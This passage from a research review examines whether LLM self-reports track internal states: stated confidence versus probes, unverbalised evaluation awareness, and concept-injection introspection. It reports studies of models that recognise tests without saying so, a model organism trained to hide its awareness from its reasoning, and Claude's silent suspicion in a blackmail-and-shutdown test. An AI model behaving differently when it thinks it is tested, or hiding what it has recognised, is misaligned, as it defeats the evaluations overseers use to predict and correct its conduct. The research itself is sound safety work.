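Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's stated confidence stays the same when the request is worded differently. They gave factual and maths questions to five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and asked for confidence in three formats:

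- a whole number from 0 to 100;
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea";
- a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and none for a pass.

Before the study, Ghosh and colleagues set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating the formats as measures of the same thing. The numbers correlated at 0.13 with the labels and −0.07 with the choices, while the labels and choices correlated at 0.25. The numbers contained little information because 87% were 90 or higher. Under the scoring rule, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds two thirds, but the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they stated a confidence of at least 90.

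Agreement between repeated samples measures confidence without asking for it. If eight of ten answers to the same question have the same meaning, the agreement is 0.8. Ghosh and colleagues compared all three kinds of measure on 842 questions, using the labels as the stated confidence:

| Measure | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
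| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between ten samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Resolution is the average squared difference between the accuracy in each bin and the overall accuracy, so higher is better. The constant rule in the earlier example has a resolution of 0. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE largely because it stayed near the models' overall accuracy of 28%, much as the constant rule would. Agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence and the best Brier score, but used about ten times as much compute.

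The probe in this study learned to predict whether the samples would disagree, not whether the answer was correct. For factual questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared it with a simple classifier that used only the words of the question. At the layer where the probe first became useful, it beat that classifier in only two of eleven comparisons. The results also come from one family of fairly small models.

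Outsiders can measure how often a closed model's answers agree, because this requires only text. But they can't use agreement to detect an error that the model makes every time. Xi and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer in every order, all the confidence measures stayed high, between 0.65 and 0.89. The probe, at 0.67, did not detect these errors either.

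### Where the gap might come from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found evidence that Google's Gemma 3 27B assesses its answer before giving a confidence rating, rather than only producing a plausible number when asked. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and, further on, a colon after which the model gave its rating. Steering at the line break changed the rating most in layers 21–25, while steering at the colon changed it most in layers 30–35. When they copied the activation at the line break from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, the rating fell, although the text was unchanged.

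These results suggest that Gemma assesses an answer as soon as it is complete, stores the assessment at the line break and retrieves it for the rating. The stored information also explained variation in the ratings that the answer's token probabilities did not. Gemma's confidence ratings appear to be based at least partly on an earlier state, whereas steering the earlier response barely changed Llama 3B's mood ratings. Gemma's ratings separated right from wrong answers only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.71.

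Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models represent how likely they are to be right but don't use this information when they state their confidence. They fitted two probes in each of several open models. The accuracy probe predicted how often the model would answer correctly in 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that asked only for an answer. The confidence probe predicted the model's stated confidence rating, using activations from a prompt that asked only for that rating. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 at every layer (1 means that the directions are the same, and 0 that they are at right angles).

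Probe directions at right angles don't by themselves prove that the two kinds of information are separate. Suppose the two numbers in each activation are always equal, as in (1, 1) and (4, 4). Probes with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but both give the same score for any given activation. Correlating the two probes' scores on the same questions would be a more direct test.

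The cosine also depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar used differences between means instead, the cosine reached 0.26 for a prompt that asked only for confidence. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in one response. They conclude that solving a problem interferes with rating confidence in the solution.

Steering gives better evidence that the confidence direction affects stated confidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting the direction lowered average stated confidence on maths problems from 45% to 18%, and adding it raised the average to 86%. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose how far to steer each confidence statement, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

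Stated confidence may also reflect how willing the model is to commit to an answer. In Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), as summarised in Tran's *Not One Belief* (2026), stated confidence was a better predictor of whether models would later abstain than of whether they were right.

### Correct answers and firmly held answers

The studies use "confidence" for several properties, and their probes learn to predict different things:

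| What the probe learns to predict | Used by | Ideal score for a wrong answer that the model always gives confidently |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is correct | Sarfati and colleagues, Xi and colleagues, Kale | Low |
| Whether repeated answers agree | Ghosh and colleagues | High |
| What confidence the model will state | Miao and Ungar | High |

Suppose a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia and states 95% confidence. That figure would match a good probe for agreement among the model's answers or for stated confidence, but not a perfect probe for correctness. A match between stated confidence and a probe therefore doesn't by itself show that the answer is likely to be right.

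Even a probe trained on correctness may instead track how persistently the model holds an answer. Tran concludes that this is true of a probe trained on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and applied without retraining when the model answered again. The probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong answer. It also rose when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it. On questions left out of the probe's training, the pattern held in Qwen2.5-7B and, after Tran cleaned up the answers, in Llama-3-8B, but not in four other models.

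Xi and colleagues' correctness probe was good at separating questions that Qwen3-14B could answer from those it couldn't, but its AUROC was only 0.65 for separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Much of what the probe read may be the question's difficulty, which a surrogate can often estimate from the same text.

### Training a model to state its probe's value

In September 2026, Xi and colleagues published a method that trains a model to state the probe's value itself:

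1. They sampled 20 responses per training question from Qwen3-14B, each with reasoning, an answer and a stated confidence.
2. They used the probe to score each response.
3. They replaced the stated confidence with the probe score, for example 85 with 66, and left the answer and the rest of the reasoning unchanged.
4. They used another language model to select responses whose wording suited the new number.
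5. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of these responses.

On the three question sets not used in training, the ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and the AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Giving all responses to a question the same average probe score lowered the ECE further, to 0.099. Fine-tuning with the original confidence numbers left the ECE at 0.522, so nearly all of the improvement in ECE came from the probe scores.

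Such training can also work without a probe. ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains the final number directly on correctness, reached an ECE of 0.125 and a higher AUROC of 0.815, but the confidence it produced was less consistent. When a response also gave a confidence in its reasoning, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the probe-based method.

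Calibration training may change a model's stated confidence much more than its internal representation of uncertainty. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that such training lowered a model's average stated confidence from 0.869 to 0.403, while its accuracy rose only from 0.345 to 0.358. Based on an analysis of the layers, the paper attributes the improvement to later layers converting activations into stated confidence more sharply. Two closed models could therefore represent uncertainty similarly but state very different levels of confidence.

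An outside user can't apply the probe-based method to a closed model, because scoring the responses requires its activations and the last step requires its weights. Even if a provider offered fine-tuning, the user could supply correctness labels but not the model's own probe scores. Scores from an open surrogate would reflect the surrogate's knowledge. The provider could use the method, but outsiders would see only better-calibrated numbers, not how the provider had achieved them. After this training, agreement between the model's stated confidence and the probe would no longer be independent evidence for either.

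### Using a closed model's stated confidence

An outsider can use stated confidence as a raw score that needs calibrating. She asks the closed model several hundred questions with known answers, from the same field and worded in the same way as her real ones, and records its accuracy at each level of stated confidence. She then uses these accuracies in place of the stated numbers. She has to repeat the test when the provider changes the model or she changes the wording or type of question.

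The AUROC on the test questions shows whether the score is worth using. A value of 0.77, which Kale found for the closed models in maths, is high enough to decide which answers to check first, but too low to trust an individual answer without checking. Asking for the confidence in a separate request after the answer may help, as may including a measure of how well repeated samples agree, where the cost allows. Neither will reveal errors the model makes consistently and with confidence.

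Stated confidence can't show what a probe would read inside the closed model. Recalibration adjusts stated confidence using which answers were correct, not using the model's activations, and two measures with the same AUROC can still disagree about individual answers. For many other internal states, outsiders have no ground truth to calibrate against. For instance, a researcher knows which of her prompts are tests, but not which ones the model represents as tests.

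## Do models say so when they internally register a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that a conversation is a test rather than ordinary use. Developers and outside evaluators rely on tests to predict how a model will behave with customers. If a model behaves more cautiously whenever it recognises a test, a good result may not carry over to ordinary use.

Evaluators usually measure models' awareness of being tested by counting how often they mention it. After the tests, a second language model, the judge, searches the reasoning and answers for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". This doesn't alter the conversation, as asking the model would. It also needs no activations, so evaluators can use it on a closed model if the provider lets them see the reasoning.

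Models now mention being tested often enough to disrupt testing. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, put the rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports 10–15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits, up from 1–3% for earlier models. An outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned testing too often.

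### Why fewer mentions may not mean less awareness

The rate of mentions depends on two quantities:

share of responses with a mention = share in which the model recognises the test × share of those in which it mentions it

A model that recognises 20% of tests and mentions half of those it recognises will mention 10% of all tests, while a model that recognises 50% but mentions only 4% of those will mention 2%. The second model would look less aware if we judged by mentions alone, even though it recognises more tests.

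Something similar may have happened with Claude. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When the institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6. However, the question may have prompted Opus 4.6 to look for clues it had not used while answering. To find out whether a model registers a test without mentioning it, researchers have to look at its activations.

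### Probe scores and mentions in six open models

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the two in Qwen, Olmo, Gemma and Nemotron models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a difference-of-means probe from 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task in different frames, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:".

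They tested the probe on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say something false. At the best layer, the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.7 in all six models, while random directions stayed near 0.5. The signal was less robust in Nemotron, where the probe worked only in the first few layers when it read the last token of the prompt.

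The models rarely mentioned testing. Heidari and colleagues collected three outputs for each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 score them from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its answer to the test). In every model, at least 93.9% of outputs scored 0, and at most 0.2% scored 2 or 3. The outputs were limited to 1,024 tokens, so the scores don't cover anything a model would have said after that.

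The probe score also hardly predicted which outputs would contain a mention, with a rank correlation below 0.19 at every layer of every model. The correlation is low partly because mentions are rare. If a share p of outputs contains a mention, even a probe that ranks all of them first reaches only √(3p(1 − p)). This limit is 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, where 6.1% of outputs scored above 0 for mentions, and 0.07 for Nemotron, where 0.17% did.

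Comparing the probe with random directions is fairer because the same limit applies to both. In four of the six models, the probe's highest correlation was below the highest for random directions. It was higher only in Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124). Reading the activation at the end of the response, after the model had written any mention of a test, didn't help.

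An unreliable judge could also weaken the correlation. When Heidari and colleagues asked the same judge for a score from 0 to 100, with looser instructions, it scored 57–67% of outputs from the post-trained Olmo models above 0, compared with 3–6% under the stricter instructions. In most of the outputs on which the two versions disagreed, the model was only reasoning about a role it had been told to play. Of 80 such outputs the researchers read, four referred to testing. The probe did no better at predicting the new scores, but nobody checked either version of the judge against human raters.

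### How a direction can cause mentions without predicting them

The probe barely predicted mentions of being tested, but steering along its direction produced them. Pushing the activations towards the evaluation side raised the average judge score by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B, the effect was irregular and some settings produced empty responses. Heidari and colleagues did not steer the other two models.

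These results are compatible. Suppose a model mentions testing when the sum of two influences exceeds 10. One is the strength of the evaluation direction, and the other is everything else that makes the remark more likely, such as a user asking the same question twice.

| Prompt | Evaluation direction | Other influences | Sum | Mention? | Sum after steering by 6 | Mention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
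| A | 4 | 1 | 5 | No | 11 | Yes |
| B | 3 | 8 | 11 | Yes | 17 | Yes |
| C | 2 | 6 | 8 | No | 14 | Yes |
| D | 3 | 2 | 5 | No | 11 | Yes |

Without steering, the correlation between scores on the evaluation direction and mentions of a test is exactly 0, because the model mentions a test on only one prompt, and that prompt's score is average. The scores vary too little to matter beside the other influences on whether the model mentions a test. Steering moves the scores far outside their usual range, and the model then mentions a test on every prompt.

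A real model might differ from this example in a way that makes the results harder to interpret. The strongest steering was about as large as the activations themselves, and might make a model write about tests without making it treat the prompt as a test. Heidari and colleagues used random directions as a control for classification and correlation, but not for steering, so part of the steering effect could come from disturbing the activations, whatever the direction. In either case, a low correlation is not evidence that a model conceals what it has recognised.

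### What each stage of training changes

Olmo's developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of training, so researchers can see at which stage mentions appear. The table gives the share of outputs that Heidari and colleagues' stricter judge scored above 0.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Olmo3-7B | Olmo3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | General text | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Example responses | 3.7% | 3.4% |
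| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Pairs of preferred and rejected responses | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Think | Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The base models already separated test prompts from ordinary ones. SFT improved the separation and changed the probe's direction. The cosine between the directions before and after SFT was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. The direction hardly changed after that, with a cosine of at least 0.998 between any two later stages. Yet the larger model's mentions of being tested rose by more than half between DPO and Think.

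A model may mention tests partly because it learned to imitate another model that did. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compared the responses used in different training stages for the same 6,735 safety prompts. Mentions of tests appeared in 21% of the SFT responses, which DeepSeek-R1 had written, compared with 8% of the preferred DPO responses and 1.6% of the rejected ones.

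Bharadwaj and Kirk found that DPO sharply reduced mentions of being tested, which they attribute to such mentions being rarer in the DPO data. A reader objected that DPO rewards whatever distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones, so it should have increased them. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rates after SFT and DPO. The studies used different prompts and judges, but all found more mentions after reinforcement learning than after DPO.

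### Recognising a test or recognising its style

Benchmark prompts differ from everyday conversations in topic, style and length, and the probe may track those differences. Heidari and colleagues reply that their 16 pairs differed only in the words that indicated an evaluation or ordinary use. This makes the direction less likely to have started out as a measure of style. But style may still have contributed to the AUROC above 0.7, because the test prompts were not matched.

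Results from Nemotron partly support the objection. When Heidari and colleagues averaged the probe score over all tokens, the probe separated MASK from WildChat in the wrong direction at the middle and late layers, with an AUROC of about 0.3. A threshold set on maths and trivia benchmarks therefore misclassified most MASK prompts. A general representation of being tested should not change sign between benchmarks. Heidari and colleagues also cite a study of 37 open models by Nayan and colleagues, in which the models' own detection of tests largely tracked the benchmark's format.

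If the probe mainly detects style, its failure to predict mentions within MASK is unsurprising, because those prompts are similar in style. A better experiment would use prompts that differ only in whether they present the situation as a test.

### Turning Claude's activations into text

Anthropic has looked for unmentioned awareness in its own closed model with a different tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of models to translate activations into text and back:

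1. The verbaliser, a modified copy of Claude, receives one activation in place of a token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, receives only the description and computes an activation from it.
3. Training adjusts both copies so that the reconstructed activation comes closer to the original.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

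FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 if every reconstruction is just the mean activation and 1 if every reconstruction is perfect. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from the mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 3, the FVE is 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

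Reconstruction could be good even if the descriptions were false, because the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. But they had first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at a given point in a text. They acknowledge that this introduced unknown biases.

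### What Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness by taking 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each conversation and generating a description for each token. They counted a conversation as showing awareness if a grading model found a reference to testing in at least one description. The grading model's judgments matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

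In one test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one run, Claude declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but a description read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Across 16 evaluations, the rate of awareness measured in this way exceeded 5% in ten. In seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some of the individual rates:

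- 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, with no mentions at all;
- 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark;
- less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai whose users had agreed to their use in training.

Counting a conversation as showing awareness when the grader flags any of 50 descriptions can inflate the rates. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of conversations would be counted by mistake. The low rate on claude.ai suggests that such errors are much rarer than that in ordinary conversations, but they could still be more common on benchmarks. For example, the grader accepted "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness, though it might mean only that Claude recognised the type of problem.

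Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried to change Claude's awareness to see whether the measure would change with it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in each, though several differences were within the noise. In all six evaluations where they tried steering, the rate rose when they steered Claude towards a representation of testing and fell when they steered away from it. The steering result is weaker evidence, because steering alters the activations that the verbaliser reads. It shows that the verbaliser responds to that representation, but not that the representation amounts to a belief.

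### Known errors, and what outsiders can repeat

The verbaliser's descriptions often include made-up details. For example, one description of a couplet about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Claims about a text's theme are more reliable than claims about its details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that don't. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what Claude suspects this way.

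The method can also miss awareness that Claude states openly. In the blackmail test, it gave a lower rate than counting Claude's mentions of being tested did. The 50 tokens covered little of each response, and even descriptions of tokens right next to a mention showed no awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how often Claude believes it is being tested.

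The researchers had causal evidence for some descriptions. They asked Claude for a random odd number after a system prompt that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the edited text back into activations, and steered Claude with the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers more often. However, Claude's original tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the set-up and did not seem to occur through the public API.

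Anthropic has released its code, along with trained autoencoders for several open models, so outsiders can examine the method but can't repeat the measurements on Claude. They can only ask Claude whether a conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this a weaker measure, because the model may put the clues together only when asked and may not answer honestly.

### Models with planted awareness

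To check such tools, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answers whenever it believes it is being evaluated. They fine-tuned it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models, called X100, that do this. Further training discouraged the model from discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning.

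With a system prompt identifying it as an X100 model, it wrote the symbol in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Adding to the prompt that this was an evaluation raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%, while adding that it was not an evaluation lowered the rate below 1% on every data set. The symbol therefore depends on more than the question's format, although the model writes it mainly for prompts that look like exam questions. In tasks that required tools, the model rarely wrote the symbol even when told that it was being evaluated.

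Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. They built one of their probes from the same 16 prompt pairs that Heidari and colleagues used. The table compares this probe's predictions with the effect of steering the model along the probe's direction.

| Prompts | Answers with the symbol | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards ordinary use | Probe's AUROC |
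|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% | 0.48 |
| EvalAwareBench (tasks with cues of testing) | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% | 0.49 |
| Triggers (another awareness benchmark) | 4.8% | 45.7% | 0.0% | 0.44 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% | 0.93 |

On the first three sets, the direction strongly affected the symbol but did not predict it, much as in Heidari and colleagues' study. The high AUROC on BBH is misleading because all of those prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97.

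Other tools did somewhat better. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.66 over the four sets. A method that translates activations into likely words reached 0.72, and a decoder trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.63. Donnelly and colleagues built these tools on the original Qwen and applied them to the retrained version, so part of the failure may come from the transfer. The gap between an open surrogate and a closed model would usually be larger than the gap between these two versions.

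Even models that haven't been trained against mentioning tests can recognise one without saying so. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* studied models that Hua and colleagues had trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when they believe they are being evaluated. By default, these models mentioned testing in nearly all the cases where the extra type hints revealed awareness. When told to answer immediately without reasoning, they often added the hints without mentioning testing. Customers who turn reasoning off may therefore see fewer mentions of testing even if the model recognises just as many tests.

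*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separated a direction for recognising the situation from one for choosing the action. Steering a model along the recognition direction made it behave more as it did in evaluations, without a matching increase in how often it mentioned being tested. When the model did mention being tested, this seemed to reinforce the change in behaviour.

### Does mentioning a test change what a model does?

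According to Bharadwaj and Kirk, Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models mentioned being tested in about 3–6% of responses to safety benchmarks, and that they refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those responses. Part of the difference could come from the prompts, because a crude harmful request may prompt both a refusal and a remark about testing. Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore compared responses to the same question. The effect of such remarks on refusals varied widely over training, though it tended to grow during reinforcement learning.

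Researchers can isolate the effect of mentioning a test by inserting a mention into a model's reasoning, or removing one, and letting the model continue. According to Heidari and colleagues' summary, Aranguri and Bloom found that mentions raised refusals in the open model Kimi K2.5, while Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found little effect in open reasoning models. Hobbhahn reports that removing test awareness increased covert misbehaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

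The content of the remark may explain some of the disagreement. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B's rate of compliance with harmful requests was 24 to 46 points higher when it thought the prompt was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the prompt was testing its limits. Averaging over both kinds of remark could hide two opposite effects.

Awareness of being tested could also affect a model's behaviour without the model mentioning it. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on benchmarks, although they did not mention being tested. When Anthropic suppressed an internal representation of testing in Claude, the model mentioned testing less and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately, according to a system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.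 Intervening on random directions had much smaller effects.

Feng and colleagues point out that such a direction might affect refusals directly, without changing how the model represents the test. They found the 5,000 neurons (single entries in the vectors that a layer computes internally) whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned testing and the rest of the reasoning. When they held these neurons at their average values for sentences that didn't mention testing, at most 1.4% of responses mentioned it. Without this change, between 12.6% and 51.8% did, depending on the model and benchmark.

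In the open model QwQ-32B, this also reduced refusals, even in responses that had contained no mention of a test. The text of the mentions accounted for only 4–10% of the reduction. About half came from the neurons' direct contribution to a known refusal direction. This could explain why refusals are more common in responses that contain such remarks, even though inserting the remarks has only a weak effect. If a closed model works the same way, discarding every response that mentions a test would remove only a small part of the effect on refusals.

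## Does a self-report validated on open models stay valid on a closed one?

When a closed model says that a prompt looks like a test, researchers who want to conclude that it also represents the prompt as one have to argue as follows:

1. In the open models, self-reports track the internal state.
2. The closed model resembles the open models in whatever makes their self-reports track that state.
3. Therefore, the closed model's self-reports also track its internal state.

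Probes and steering can show that self-reports track a state in Llama or Qwen, but not that Claude or GPT resembles these models in the relevant way. General similarity isn't enough, because two models can represent a prompt in the same way and still describe it differently.

Outsiders can't test the second premise directly, but a provider can run the experiment on its own models, as Anthropic has done. Researchers can also check the argument by treating an open model as if it were closed, predicting its results from other open models, and comparing the predictions with the actual results.

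### Concept injection in Claude

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, ran his concept-injection experiment on nine of the company's closed models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, using vectors for 50 words. He told each model beforehand that a researcher could inject thoughts into it. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

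Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. None of the nine models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%.

With rates like these, a report is much better evidence than a denial. Suppose a model reports a thought in 20 of 100 trials with an injection and in none of 100 trials without one. All 20 reports are correct, but 80 of the 180 denials are wrong. Lindsey stresses in the journal-style version of his paper that "failures of introspection remain the norm".

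The wording of the question also matters. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But the model seemed to recognise the injected concept in only two of the 50 trials. Validating one question therefore doesn't show that another question about the same state works equally well.

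Different self-reports may also depend on different mechanisms within one model. In another experiment, Lindsey replaced Claude's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called it an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before the answer, Claude more often said it had intended the word. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best slightly past the middle of the model and failed at the layer where the model best detected injected thoughts, about two thirds of the way through.

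Lindsey also compared models that had the same pretraining but different post-training. Anthropic had trained "helpful-only" variants of several models to avoid refusals, with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. Some of these variants often raised false alarms, reporting thoughts that nobody had injected, while others detected injections better than the versions Anthropic released. The base models, which had no post-training, also raised false alarms often, and none named the right concept more often than it raised a false alarm. If the validity of self-reports can change this much between two versions of one model, it could easily change between Llama and Claude.

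### The same test in open models

An independent attempt to repeat the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open Llama model, had no successes in 400 trials with an injection and no false alarms in 80 trials without one. It tested only two concepts, love and text in capital letters, and used a compressed version of the model. Weak injections didn't bring up the concept, while strong ones turned the answers into nonsense.

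*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* tested 821 concepts on the same Llama model and on Qwen3-235B, with more success. At the best layer, Llama reported an injection in 31.7% of coherent answers and Qwen in 53.9%. Neither model raised a false alarm, in 50 trials for Llama and 30 for Qwen.

The two results for Llama may be compatible. Lederman and Mahowald found the highest detection rate when injecting at layer 30 and the lowest, 4.3%, at layer 70. The failed attempt injected only at layer 70 and later, and its main setting copied the relative depth that had worked best in Claude. At layer 80, Llama named the right concept in only 0.7% of coherent answers in Lederman and Mahowald's study. At that rate, 400 trials would produce about three successes on average, so finding none isn't very surprising. The depth that suited Claude was a poor choice for Llama, and someone transferring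 a method from an open model to a closed one could make the same mistake without being able to discover it.

The positive result has weaknesses too. Lederman and Mahowald discarded incoherent answers and kept settings in which as few as 5% of answers were coherent. For Llama, they also kept only injection strengths at which detection peaked at 25% or more, which favours high detection rates. At many layers, the steered models said "yes" about as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about themselves. Even at one of Qwen's best settings, the steered model claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the whole effect.

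The models were also much better at detecting an injection than at naming its content. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering Qwen before it began its answer, it still detected injections almost as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less when the injection was at later layers. They conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is. If so, an open model's self-reports could be valid evidence that its activations are unusual but not of what they represent. Finding out whether a closed model suspects it is being tested requires a valid report of the content.

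### Eight small models that denied any change

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a more general failure. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, while they processed benchmark questions, then asked them whether anything in their computation had changed. He also asked this in unaltered trials, for comparison. In the largest experiment, with 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered trials, the models' answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

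The altered activations did contain the information, since a probe distinguished altered from unaltered trials with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. Ferrara also fine-tuned the Qwen model on 800 examples to report one type of alteration. It then answered correctly in all 100 altered and 100 unaltered test trials, so his method can detect a model that reports such changes.

The precise estimate comes from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B alone. The experiment with all eight models had only 508 usable pairs, and the results for individual models varied widely in both directions. The estimate also depends on how Ferrara treated answers his software couldn't read. When he counted them as showing no sign of a change instead of leaving out the pairs that contained them, the measured advantage fell by 32 times its original size and became negative.

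About two thirds of the 11,216 pairs came from Qwen2.5-7B, which almost always answered that nothing had changed. A constant answer has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, regardless of what information the model has. The result shows that asking this model for a yes or no is useless, but another kind of answer may still contain some information. When Ferrara asked Qwen how confident it was in its "no", its confidence was lower in altered trials, with an AUROC of 0.647. He first took this as a sign that the model could tell when its report was correct. *OWMI*, the documentation for his software, corrects that interpretation by explaining that because Qwen always said "no", its report was correct exactly when nothing had changed.

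Ferrara's alterations also had no known meaning, whereas Lindsey injected vectors for particular words. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters had to say at which of ten tokens the researchers had injected a concept, or answer "none". Across six ways of labelling the tokens, the models averaged 44–66% correct on trials with an injection, compared with 10% for random guessing among the tokens. With random vectors of the same length, they did worse than guessing. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that worked best in an earlier round. Still, small open models can report some changes to their activations when asked a suitable question.

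Open models can therefore mislead researchers in either direction. Someone who had studied only Ferrara's models would have predicted that Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't report an injection, although it sometimes can. Qwen3-235B reported more than half of the injections at its best layer, so someone who had studied only that model might have trusted an older Claude model's denials. But according to Lindsey, some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises.

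### When the probe works before the self-report does

A self-report does not necessarily transfer between two models just because a probe works equally well in both. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) provide a counterexample within a single model in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations for one of them, and asked the model which one. They also tested whether a probe could identify the sentence from the model's activations. They repeated this on copies of the model that its developers had saved during training.

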